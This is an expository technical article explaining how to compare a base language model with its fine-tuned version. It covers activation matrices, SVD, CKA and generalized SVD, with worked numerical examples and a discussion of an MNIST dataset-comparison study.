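# Comparing two neural networks through shared and model-specific subspaces

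## Activations, subspaces and what makes two models comparable

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. Each number in that result is the output of one neuron, and the neurons' outputs for a given input are the network's activations. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) point out that two networks can give similar answers from different activations, or the reverse. To learn how training changed the inside of a network, researchers therefore have to look at its activations as well as its outputs.

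The comparison matters most for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Developers train a base model on a large, general body of data. They then fine-tune it by further adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, using narrower data such as medical text or examples of following instructions. One way to compare the two models is to divide the space of possible activations into directions that both models use and directions that mainly one uses.

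### The activation matrix

An activation matrix is a table of a layer's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Let $A$ be the table for the base model and $B$ the table for the fine-tuned model. Here is an invented case with two neurons and four inputs.

| Input | $A$, neuron 1 | $A$, neuron 2 | $B$, neuron 1 | $B$, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
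| 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 3 |

Every column averages zero. Columns of real activations rarely do, so researchers usually centre them by subtracting each neuron's mean. But if fine-tuning added the same vector to the activations on every input, the centred tables would not show the change.

### Directions, subspaces and the Gram matrix

With two neurons, each row of the table is a point in a plane. A direction is a unit vector $v$ in that plane and represents a weighted combination of neurons. For example, neuron 1 alone is the direction $(1, 0)$. The "sum" direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ captures what the two neurons do together, and the "difference" direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ captures what they do in opposition. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, two give a plane, and layers with thousands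 of neurons can have subspaces with many more dimensions.

A model uses a direction to the degree that its activations vary along it. To measure this, project every row onto $v$, square the results and add them up, which gives $\|Av\|^2$, the squared strength of $v$. All the information needed for any direction sits in one small matrix, the Gram matrix $A^\top A$, because $\|Av\|^2 = v^\top (A^\top A) v$. In the example,

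$$A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 6 \\ 6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^\top B = \begin{pmatrix} 26 & -10 \\ -10 & 26 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix describes a single neuron, and each off-diagonal entry measures how the activations of two neurons vary together. If the data are centred, the Gram matrix equals the covariance matrix up to a constant factor.

Each neuron has a squared strength of 10 in the base model and 26 in the fine-tuned one, so the fine-tuned layer looks more active everywhere. Measured along the sum and difference directions instead, only the difference direction changes. The squared strength along the sum direction is 16 in both models, while along the difference direction it rises from 4 in the base model to 36 in the fine-tuned one. The sum direction belongs to the shared subspace, which contains the directions that both models use to a comparable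 degree. Whether the difference direction counts as model-specific depends on a threshold, because the base model also uses it, at one-ninth of the squared strength. A direction is called exclusive to one model if the other does not use it at all.

### Singular value decomposition and principal angles

The sum and difference directions came out of thin air above. The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such directions for a single matrix. It writes

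$$A = U \Sigma V^\top,$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in neuron space, the columns of $U$ are perpendicular patterns across the inputs, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds a strength, or singular value, for each pair. For the base layer the first neuron direction is the sum direction, with singular value 4. Its input pattern is $(1, -1, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$: input 1 high, input 2 low, inputs 3 and 4 absent. The second is the difference direction, with singular value 2, and only inputs 3 and 4 drive it. The squares, 16 and 4, are the squared strengths from before, and they are also the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. If an analyst keeps only the first $k$ directions, the result is the closest approximation to $A$ that any $k$ directions can give.

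Separate SVDs of $A$ and $B$ generally give different sets of directions. Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces lie. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. If the columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the respective subspaces, the singular values of $V_A^\top V_B$ are the cosines of these angles. An angle of 0 degrees means the subspaces share a direction, and an angle of 90 degrees means the paired directions are perpendicular.

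In the two-neuron layer, the strongest direction of the base model is the sum and the strongest direction of the fine-tuned model is the difference, so the principal angle between them is 90 degrees. If we keep two directions from each model instead of one, both angles are zero, because each pair spans the whole plane. The result changes from "entirely different" to "identical" only because we kept more directions, while the actual difference between the models is how strongly the activations vary along a direction that both already had. Angles between subspaces don't measure this strength, so a useful comparison needs both angles and strengths.

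### Where a model's coordinates come from

The discussion so far assumes that neuron 1 in $A$ and neuron 1 in $B$ are the same neuron. Whether they are depends on how the two models were made. The important case is the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it as input, and "writes" to the stream by adding its result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for layers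 to pass information through separate subspaces. *Talking Heads* identifies one such subspace, with three dimensions, in the language model GPT-2. An activation matrix for the stream has one row per token and one column per coordinate, with each coordinate treated as a neuron.

These coordinates are arbitrary in a precise sense: one can rotate the stream without changing what the model does. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the short algebra. Let $x$ be the stream vector, written as a column, and let a block of the network add

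$$F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the non-linear step. Choose any rotation $Q$, and replace $x$ by $Qx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$. The rotations cancel on the way in, and the block now adds $QF(x)$. The new stream is $Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x))$, which is the old one, rotated. If every matrix that touches the stream gets the same treatment, the model's outputs stay as they were while every number in the stream changes.

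The exception is a rescaling step between blocks. One common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so singles out one direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal. The other, RMSNorm, only rescales, and *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, notes that it leaves the symmetry exact. (Any learned multiplier for each coordinate first has to go into the neighbouring weights.)

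The hidden neurons inside a block can be transformed in fewer ways without changing the result. Because $\sigma$ typically acts on each neuron separately, they can be reordered but not given a general rotation. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) uses this to reorder one network's hidden neurons to match another's before merging the two sets of weights.

So the function a network computes does not determine which coordinate carries what, and the starting weights strongly influence it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains why for hidden neurons. Standard random initialisation favours no ordering of the neurons, and the usual training rules treat them all alike, so shuffling them before training produces the same trained network with its neurons shuffled. The trained network therefore keeps the neuron numbering it started with.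 Two random initialisations have unrelated numberings, but a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so $B$ equals $A$ in every entry before the first update.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments support this. They took 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, matched the hidden neurons of one model with the most similar neurons of another, and checked whether the matches followed the original numbering. The matches did so far more often than chance would predict for all 69 pairs of models with a common ancestor. These models included Llemma, which had been trained on 750 billion tokens in addition to those used for its ancestor, Llama 2, an increase of over a third. The matches followed the numbering no better than chance for unrelated models, or for two models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from different random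 starts. The test is very good at detecting a common numbering, but even a tiny p-value does not measure how far each neuron's role has changed.

The evidence for the residual stream is thinner. In the single-author preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine small language models, each with about 70 million parameters, trained from different random starts. He trained a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary of features that reconstructs activations, on one model and applied it to the others. In the middle and later layers it did worse than predicting the mean activation. After he fitted a single rotation for each pair of models, the autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. This is less impressive than it looks, because random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 94 to 98 per cent in his still smaller test model. The rotation aligned the overall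 shape of the activations, but individual features matched only loosely afterwards. McCann also found drift within one training run, where a dictionary from step 3,000 failed at step 143,000 until he rotated the activations. Most of a model's pre-training lies between those two steps, so the case is more extreme than ordinary fine-tuning, but it shows that a common start doesn't guarantee common coordinates later.

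### Holding the neurons or the inputs in common

Two activation matrices have two sides, and a comparison needs at least one of them to match.

A neuron-side comparison assumes that both models use the same neuron coordinates. It works with the Gram matrices $A^\top A$ and $B^\top B$, which have one row and one column per neuron. The two models can have different inputs, and even different numbers of them, but the comparison then mixes differences in the data with differences between the models. Generalized SVD (GSVD), which gives two matrices a common set of axes, is a neuron-side method when the matrices' columns correspond.

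An input-side comparison requires only that both models receive the same inputs in the same order, so the layers can have different widths and unrelated coordinates. It can start from $AA^\top$ and $BB^\top$, whose entries measure how similar two inputs are in a layer's activations. Canonical correlation analysis is one example. It looks for a combination of neurons in each model such that the two combinations rise and fall together across the inputs.

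Comparing two networks neuron by neuron can show false differences if their neuron coordinates don't correspond. Suppose a third network's activations are those of the base layer rotated by 90 degrees, so that $(2, 2)$ becomes $(-2, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$. The two layers carry the same information and have the same $AA^\top$. On the neuron side, however, the third network appears to use the difference direction four times as much as the base model (16 against 4) and the sum direction a quarter as much. Both differences come only from the choice of coordinates. Conversely, an input-side comparison would miss a real change if fine-tuning moved a signal from one neuron direction to another that later layers treat differently.

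A base model and its fine-tuned version are an unusual pair because an analyst can give both the same inputs and has some reason to expect their activation coordinates to correspond.

### What a single similarity score leaves out

Much of the literature reduces the comparison to one number. A common choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. For centred activations its linear form is

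$$\mathrm{CKA}(A, B) = \frac{\|B^\top A\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F\,\|B^\top B\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of the entrywise products of $AA^\top$ and $BB^\top$, so CKA is an input-side measure: it is high when pairs of inputs that are alike in one model are alike in the other. It runs from 0 to 1, and one can read it as the cosine of the angle between the two tables of similarities. Rotating either layer or rescaling it as a whole leaves the score unchanged. The rotated network above therefore scores exactly 1 against the base layer, and the fine-tuned one scores 0.62.

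CKA is good at matching corresponding layers across networks. Kornblith and colleagues tested it on ten image classifiers with the same architecture and different random starts, and it identified the corresponding layer in another network 99.3 per cent of the time. Its absolute values are harder to interpret. Kornblith and colleagues found that similarity between random starts rises towards 1 as networks get wider, whereas Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, report only values below 0.05 for two networks trained on chest X-rays from random starts. Two networks fine-tuned from one parent reached 0.82 in one layer. The studies differ in architecture, data and task, so a CKA value means little without a reference pair from the same set-up.

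Even a trustworthy CKA value would not identify the directions that produced it. In terms of the SVD, CKA sums the squared overlaps between all pairs of input patterns, one from each model, weighted by the variance each pattern carries, and the individual terms are lost in the sum. Suppose a base layer uses two perpendicular directions equally, each with its own input pattern, and fine-tuning triples the strength of one of them. CKA is 0.78 whichever direction was strengthened. The weighting can also hide a small change. If the base model has squared strengths of 100 and 0 on two directions and the fine-tuned model has 100 and 1, CKA is 0.99995 even though only the fine-tuned model uses the second direction.

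Kornblith and colleagues partly broke down the sum. They took one network's input patterns one at a time and examined how the other network's similarity table acted on each. In the layer before the output, which had 64 neurons, the two networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes. This method measures the size of the shared subspace in terms of inputs, but because it starts from one network's patterns, it would miss any pattern that only the other network has.

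To compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, we therefore have to identify which directions both models use and which belong mainly or wholly to one. We also have to establish whether fine-tuning produced a direction that seems specific to one model, because the choice of coordinates or threshold could also have produced it.

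## How generalized SVD divides two sets of activations

In the two-neuron layer above, the sum and difference directions suited both models because the two Gram matrices had the same perpendicular eigenvectors. Real pairs of models almost never have this property, so separate SVDs give each model its own axes. GSVD does not require perpendicular axes, so it can fit both activation matrices exactly with one shared set, giving each model a separate strength on each axis.

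### The factorization

Suppose $A$ and $B$ each have $n$ columns, one per neuron, and at least $n$ rows. GSVD writes

$$A = U_A C X^\top, \qquad B = U_B S X^\top, \qquad C^2 + S^2 = I.$$

The columns of $X$, written $x_1, \dots, x_n$, are the common axes in neuron space. They are linearly independent but usually not perpendicular or of unit length. Each model has its own matrix, $U_A$ or $U_B$, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that describe how the activity on each axis varies across the inputs. The diagonal matrices $C$ and $S$ hold the strengths, $c_i$ for the base model and $s_i$ for the fine-tuned one.

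Because $c_i^2 + s_i^2 = 1$, the two strengths on an axis are the cosine and sine of an angle $\theta_i$. At 0 degrees only the base model uses the axis, at 90 degrees only the fine-tuned model does, and at 45 degrees both use it equally. The strength ratio carries the same information:

$$\rho_i = \frac{s_i^2}{c_i^2} = \tan^2\theta_i.$$

Edelman and Wang (2019), in *The GSVD*, explain the GSVD using trigonometry. If $A$ and $B$ were single numbers $a$ and $b$, they would be the legs of a right triangle with hypotenuse $h = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. The cosine $a/h$ and the sine $b/h$ would give their relative sizes, and $h$ the overall scale. GSVD does this in $n$ directions at once, with the scale stored in $X$. They cite work by Orly Alter and colleagues, who compared gene-expression tables from humans and yeast and used the angles to sort the common axes into mostly human, mostly yeast and mixed.

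Charles Van Loan introduced the factorization in 1976. As Zhang (2015) recounts in *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond*, Van Loan's version required one of the two matrices to have at least as many rows as columns. In 1981 Christopher Paige and Michael Saunders removed this condition, so the matrices need only have the same number of columns. MATLAB returns the factors in the form above, while R and Julia split $X^\top$ further into a triangular and an orthogonal matrix.

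### Deriving the common axes

The derivation begins by stacking $A$ on top of $B$. If the columns of the stack are linearly independent, it has a QR factorization:

$$\begin{pmatrix} A \\ B \end{pmatrix} = QR,$$

where $Q$ has perpendicular unit columns and $R$ is an invertible $n \times n$ triangular matrix. Now cut $Q$ at the row where $A$ ends. This gives $A = Q_A R$ and $B = Q_B R$, so the two matrices already have a factor in common. What remains is to make $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ diagonal in the same coordinates.

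They can be, because the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors and therefore

$$Q_A^\top Q_A + Q_B^\top Q_B = I.$$

Take the ordinary SVD of the upper part, $Q_A = U_A C Z^\top$, and substitute it:

$$Q_B^\top Q_B = I - Z C^2 Z^\top = Z (I - C^2) Z^\top.$$

The rotation $Z$ that diagonalizes one part therefore also diagonalizes the other. The columns of $Q_B Z$ are perpendicular, and their lengths are $s_i = \sqrt{1 - c_i^2}$. Dividing each column by its length gives $U_B$, so $Q_B = U_B S Z^\top$. If a length is zero, any unit vector perpendicular to the other columns of $U_B$ can be used for that column. Mathematicians call this joint factorization of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ the CS decomposition, for cosine and sine. Setting $X = R^\top Z$ then gives the GSVD. Zhang's proof takes the same steps but starts with an SVD of the stack, so it also covers a stack whose columns are linearly dependent.

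The same axes come out of the Gram matrices. Write $G_A = A^\top A$ and $G_B = B^\top B$. From the factorization,

$$G_A = X C^2 X^\top, \qquad G_B = X S^2 X^\top, \qquad G_A + G_B = X X^\top.$$

Let $w_i$ be the $i$-th column of the inverse of $X^\top$. Then $G_A w_i = c_i^2 x_i$ and $G_B w_i = s_i^2 x_i$, which means

$$G_B w_i = \rho_i\, G_A w_i.$$

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem whose eigenvalues are the strength ratios $\rho_i$. For any direction $w$ in neuron space, the quotient $\|Bw\|^2 / \|Aw\|^2$ is a weighted average of the $\rho_i$, so the largest $\rho_i$ is the greatest relative increase along any direction and the smallest is the greatest relative decrease.

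The axes are unique up to sign if all the ratios differ. If several axes have the same ratio, only the subspace they span is determined, and the software chooses axes within it arbitrarily. After light fine-tuning, many ratios may be close to 1, and an analyst should not interpret the individual axes in that group.

Zhang gives the number of operations as proportional to $N n \min(N, n)$ for $N$ rows in total. With 100,000 tokens per model and 4,096 neurons, that is about 3.4 trillion operations up to a constant factor, a small job for one modern accelerator. An analyst can save memory by accumulating each model's Gram matrix batch by batch and solving the eigenvalue problem, but this loses precision because the Gram matrix squares the strengths. A direction 10,000 times weaker than the strongest becomes 100 million times weaker, which is below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. LAPACK,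 a standard linear algebra library, works on the original matrices instead. According to Netlib's *Generalized (or Quotient) Singular Value Decomposition*, its routines first reduce both matrices to triangular form.

### Exclusive and common directions

GSVD sorts its axes into three blocks, and the ranks of the matrices fix the size of each one. The rank is the number of independent directions that a matrix contains. Let $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r$ be the ranks of $A$, $B$ and the stack. Edelman and Wang give these counts:

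| Block | Strengths | Number of axes |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the base model | $c_i = 1$, $s_i = 0$ | $r - r_B$ |
| Common to both models | both above 0 | $r_A + r_B - r$ |
| Exclusive to the fine-tuned model | $c_i = 0$, $s_i = 1$ | $r - r_A$ |

"Common" is a weaker condition than "shared" here. An axis is common if it has non-zero strength in both models, even if the strengths differ by a factor of a million.

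An analyst needs plenty of inputs because the number of exclusive axes depends on how many are used. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, 10,000 inputs per model will usually give both matrices full rank through noise alone, and then every axis is common. With only 1,000 inputs per model, the stack has 2,000 rows. Two thousand vectors in 4,096 dimensions are normally linearly independent even if they come in nearly identical pairs, so each matrix has rank 1,000 and the stack has rank 2,000. The table then gives 1,000 axes exclusive to each model and none in common, even if fine-tuning changed every activation only slightly. With 3,000 inputs per model, there are 1,096 exclusive axes on each side and 1,904 common ones.

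A shortage of inputs can also make a popular shortcut inaccurate. The shortcut is to compute the singular values of $BA^{\dagger}$ instead of the full GSVD, where $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of the base matrix $A$. These values equal the square roots of the strength ratios when $A$ has full column rank. Edelman and Wang show that the two can differ when $A$ lacks a direction that $B$ has. In their smallest example, where $B$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4 and $A$ is the single row $(1, 1)$, GSVD gives 2.4 and the shortcut gives 2.5.

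### A worked example

Suppose the base model's two neurons are uncorrelated and the first is stronger. Fine-tuning then adds new activity that drives both neurons equally, with squared strength 3 on each neuron:

$$G_A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_B = G_A + 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

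Three inputs are enough to produce these matrices if we skip centring. The base model's activations could be $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. The fine-tuned model's activations would be the same on the first two inputs but $(\sqrt3, \sqrt3)$ on the third, so the planted change is in the direction $(1, 1)$.

Applying SVD separately to each model's activations does not recover the planted direction, $(1, 1)$. The base model's strongest direction is neuron 1, or $(1, 0)$. The fine-tuned model's strongest direction is about $(1, 0.62)$, which lies between neuron 1 and the planted direction, about 32 degrees from neuron 1.

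For GSVD, solve $G_B w = \rho\, G_A w$. Multiplying by the inverse of $G_A$ gives

$$G_A^{-1} G_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.75 & 0.75 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with trace 5.75 and determinant 4.75. The eigenvalues therefore satisfy $\rho^2 - 5.75\rho + 4.75 = 0$, and the strength ratios are 1 and 4.75. The angles are 45 degrees and about 65.4 degrees. One axis did not change, and the other became almost five times as strong in squared terms.

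The solution $w$ for the ratio 4.75 is $(1, 4)$, which is not the planted direction. The planted direction appears when we compute the matching column of $X$, which is proportional to $G_A w$:

$$G_A \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the ratio 1, the solution is $w = (1, -1)$ and the matching column of $X$ is proportional to $(4, -1)$. Written along the two columns of $X$, the Gram matrices are

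$$G_A = 0.2 \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.8 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

$$G_B = 0.2 \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + 3.8 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first term is the same in both models. The second grows by 3, the amount planted, and $3.8 / 0.8 = 4.75$.

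A GSVD angle compares how strongly two models use one axis. It does not measure how far apart two directions lie, so the angles of 45 and 65.4 degrees are not principal angles, which are both zero here. Edelman and Wang caution against a similar confusion with the principal angles between the column spaces of $A$ and $B$.

### Patterns and filters

The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 4)$ belong to the same component but have different uses. A pattern, a column $x_i$ of $X$, is the direction in which the activation vector moves as the component becomes more active. The matching filter $w_i$ is the direction onto which one projects the activations to read out the component.

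The pattern $(1, 1)$ and the filter $(1, 4)$ differ because the filter has to exclude the other component. Projecting onto $(1, 1)$ to measure the planted component also picks up the unchanged component $(4, -1)$, since the dot product of the two vectors is 3. The filter avoids this because it is perpendicular to $(4, -1)$. It gives more weight to neuron 2, which was quieter in the base model, so new activity stands out more there. The squared strength rises by a factor of 4.75 along the filter, but only 3.4 along $(1, 1)$. Patterns and filters are the same up to length when the two Gram matrices have the same perpendicular eigenvectors, as in the sum-and-difference layer.

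An experimenter therefore uses the pattern to add the component to a model's activations and the filter to measure it. To remove the component, the experimenter scales the two vectors so that $w_i^\top x_i = 1$, then subtracts the pattern multiplied by the filter's dot product with the activation vector.

The recovery of $(1, 1)$ is an instance of a general result. If fine-tuning adds activity along any direction $d$, and that activity is uncorrelated with the base layer's activity, then $G_B = G_A + \alpha\, d d^\top$ for some positive $\alpha$. If $G_A$ is invertible, one ratio equals $1 + \alpha\, d^\top G_A^{-1} d$, with $d$ as its pattern, and all the others equal 1. With several planted directions, the patterns with ratios above 1 still span the same subspace as the planted directions, but each pattern is usually a mixture of them.

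The condition that the new activity be uncorrelated is a strong one, because fine-tuning can also copy an existing signal somewhere new. Start from the same base layer and let the fine-tuned model add neuron 1's activation to neuron 2, so that $(a_1, a_2)$ becomes $(a_1, a_2 + a_1)$. Now

$$G_B = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the ratios are about 5.83 and 0.17. The patterns are about $(1, 1.21)$ and $(1, -0.21)$, although the change was written to neuron 2 alone, along $(0, 1)$. The low ratio looks as if fine-tuning had suppressed something. In fact it removed no information. The two neurons now rise and fall together, so a filter that subtracts one from the other gives a weaker signal than before. One simple change has produced two changed axes in opposite directions, and an analyst who counts the axes with ratios far from 1 has not counted the changes that fine-tuning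 made.

### Weak directions, truncation and regularization

GSVD measures each model's activity relative to the pooled activity of both. Applying the filters to the activations turns the pooled Gram matrix $G_A + G_B$ into the identity, so every axis has a pooled squared strength of exactly 1, whether it carried half of the original activity or a billionth of it.

One advantage of GSVD is that the strength ratios stay the same if both models receive the same invertible linear change of coordinates. A rotation or a rescaling of individual neurons therefore doesn't affect the result, as long as both models share it. GSVD also detects small changes that CKA can miss. In the earlier case where CKA was 0.99995, the strength ratios are 1 and infinity.

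The disadvantage is that noise also receives full weight. A direction whose squared strength goes from 0.001 to 0.004 has a ratio of 4, almost as high as the planted direction's ratio in the worked example. An analyst should therefore report each ratio with the amount of squared activity on its axis. For a pattern $x_i$, this amount is $c_i^2 \|x_i\|^2$ in the base model and $s_i^2 \|x_i\|^2$ in the fine-tuned model, and summing over the axes gives each model's total. In the worked example, the component $(1, 1)$ accounts for 1.6 of the base model's total of 5 and 7.6 of the fine-tuned model's total of 11.

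One remedy for noise is truncation, in which the analyst takes an SVD of the stack, keeps the strongest $k$ directions and applies GSVD within them. But the strongest directions may not be the ones that changed. In the worked example, keeping only the strongest pooled direction, about $(1, 0.41)$, gives a single ratio of 2.44, which mixes the unchanged component with the planted one and is accurate for neither. Edelman and Wang suggest another reduction, which keeps the GSVD axes with the longest patterns. This preserves their ratios but still drops any weak axis that only one model uses.

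Regularization makes no hard cut. It adds a small constant $\gamma$ to every diagonal entry of both Gram matrices, which has the same effect as giving both models $n$ extra inputs that activate each neuron separately and weakly. The effect on a ratio depends on how the direction's strength compares with $\gamma$:

| Squared strength, base → fine-tuned | Ratio, no regularization | $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 10$ |
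|---|---|---|---|
| 100 → 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 → 1 | infinite | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 → 0.004 | 4 | 1.03 | 1.0003 |

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the new direction stands out and the noise disappears, but with $\gamma = 10$, both disappear. The constant also makes the ratios depend on units again, because rescaling one neuron now changes them. No value of $\gamma$ suits every purpose, so the analyst should try several and check which axes remain.

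### Where to put the threshold

Neither direction in the worked example is exclusive to one model. The direction $(1, 1)$ belongs to the model-specific subspace with a cut-off ratio of 4 but not with a cut-off of 5, and there is no mathematical reason in GSVD to prefer either cut-off.

Before interpreting the ratios, the analyst should divide each Gram matrix by its number of rows, because every ratio doubles if $B$ has twice as many rows as $A$. The analyst should also divide the ratios by their median to remove any factor common to all of them. For example, if fine-tuning multiplied all activations by 1.5, every ratio would be 2.25 and no direction would stand out.

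Sampling error also spreads the ratios. Edelman and Wang link the squared cosines of two random Gaussian matrices to the Jacobi ensemble, a well-studied family of probability distributions. For large matrices, random matrix theory gives the range in which nearly all the ratios fall when both matrices are independent samples from the same source:

| Inputs per neuron, each matrix | Range of ratios with no real difference |
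|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 to 14 |
| 10 | 0.39 to 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.75 to 1.33 |

With two inputs per neuron, a ratio of 4.75 could come from sampling error alone. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so real activations need more tokens than the table suggests. When both models receive the same inputs, the spread is much smaller because they share most of the sampling error, and two identical models give ratios of exactly 1. It is therefore better to use the same inputs, even though the neuron-side comparison does not require it.

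### A per-sample angle, tested on images

The angle $\theta_i$ belongs to an axis. Sobrinho, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *GSVD for Geometry-Grounded Dataset Comparison*, defined a similar angle for a single sample. They compared two sets of images rather than two models, so their columns are pixels where ours are neurons. (They store one image per column. Their matrices are the transposes of $A$ and $B$ here, and their $H$ is our $X$.)

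Let $z$ be an image. Try to build it as a weighted sum of the images in the first dataset, with weights $p$, and as a weighted sum of those in the second, with weights $q$:

$$A^\top p = z = B^\top q.$$

If many sets of weights work, take the one with the smallest length. This length is a cost. An image that lies along a direction in which the dataset varies a lot needs only small weights, and an unusual image needs large ones. The alignment angle compares the costs:

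$$\theta(z) = \arctan\frac{\|p\|}{\|q\|}.$$

An angle near 0 degrees means the first dataset can build the image using coefficients with a smaller norm, and an angle near 90 degrees means the second can. At 45 degrees, the two norms are equal. The definition covers only images in the span of both datasets, because a dataset cannot build an image outside its span.

GSVD makes the score easy to compute. If we write $z$ in the common axes as $z = Xt$ and all strengths are positive, the two quantities that the score compares are the lengths of $C^{-1}t$ and $S^{-1}t$. When $z$ is a pattern $x_i$, its score is the angle of that axis, $\theta_i$. In the worked example, the pattern $(1, 1)$ scores 65.4 degrees, while the filter $(1, 4)$, treated as a sample, scores 61.4. Sobrinho and colleagues prove that, among all samples in both spans, the patterns at the two ends of the common block have the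 largest and smallest angles. The sample score therefore peaks along a pattern, whereas the strength ratio peaks along a filter. The two problems are related by duality. Chu, Funderlic and Golub developed a theory of this duality in *On a Variational Formulation of the Generalized Singular Value Decomposition* and found that the intersection of the two row spaces, where the alignment angle is defined, plays a key role in it.

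Anyone implementing the method will need to correct one printed formula. The weights that Sobrinho and colleagues give for the sample with the smallest angle do not produce the same image from both datasets, because the weights for the first dataset contain the factor $c/s$ instead of $s/c$.

For their main experiment they used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, so each data matrix had 784 columns. For each pair of digits they drew 900 training images of each digit at random, centred them and computed the GSVD. They then calculated the angle for every test image of either digit and drew one histogram per digit. They measured how well the histograms separate using the Fisher–Rao distance with 30 bins, which is 0 for identical histograms and $\pi$ for histograms with no overlap. The cosine of half this distance is the overlap of the histograms on a scale from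 0 to 1.

| Digits | Fisher–Rao distance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 7 | 2.77 | 0.18 |
| 1 and 5 | 2.73 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 9 | 2.67 | 0.24 |
| 4 and 9 | 2.34 | 0.39 |

The digits 4 and 9, which look alike, overlap about twice as much as 0 and 7, and more of their images have angles near 45 degrees. The axes also correspond to visible features of the digits. When Sobrinho and colleagues displayed the patterns for 4 and 9 as images, the one at the "4" end had sharp edges like those of a 4, the one at the "9" end had rounded contours, and one from the middle blended the two. They repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, without further tuning. T-shirts and sneakers separated well, but sneakers and ankle boots overlapped.

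These results match what one would expect from looking at the images, but they are not a test of accuracy. Sobrinho and colleagues turn the angle into a classifier with a threshold at 45 degrees, but they offer it only as an illustration and do not benchmark it. Nobody added a known difference to the images, so the experiment also cannot establish whether the axes are correct.

The per-sample score also fails on axes exclusive to one dataset, which are the axes that matter most when comparing models. A test image need not lie in both spans, so the formula uses pseudoinverses, which replace the reciprocal of zero with zero. On an axis exclusive to the second dataset, $c_i = 0$ and $s_i = 1$. The first dataset cannot build an image along this axis, so $1/c_i$ should be treated as infinite. The pseudoinverse sets it to zero instead, and the image scores 0 degrees, the value for an image that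 belongs entirely to the first dataset. The truncation that Sobrinho and colleagues recommend for numerical stability extends the problem to axes that are almost exclusive. If $A$ and $B$ held activations from a base model and its fine-tuned version, a direction that only the fine-tuned model uses would score as typical of the base model. The angle $\theta_i$ of the axis itself is correct at 90 degrees, so the fault lies in the per-sample formula and not in GSVD.

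Sobrinho and colleagues say they have not studied samples outside both spans, or the effects of noise, preprocessing, the choice of rank and truncation. They also say that GSVD is hard to apply to large problems because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of columns. They suggest applying the angle to embeddings from pretrained networks in future work. Comparing networks also raises the problem of matching their neurons, which doesn't arise with images because a given pixel is in the same place in every picture.

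## When the shared-axes assumption fails

GSVD finds common axes for any two activation matrices with the same number of columns, even if the matrices come from unrelated networks. When the stacked data have full column rank, those axes diagonalize both Gram matrices exactly, so an exact fit is not evidence that the two models share axes.

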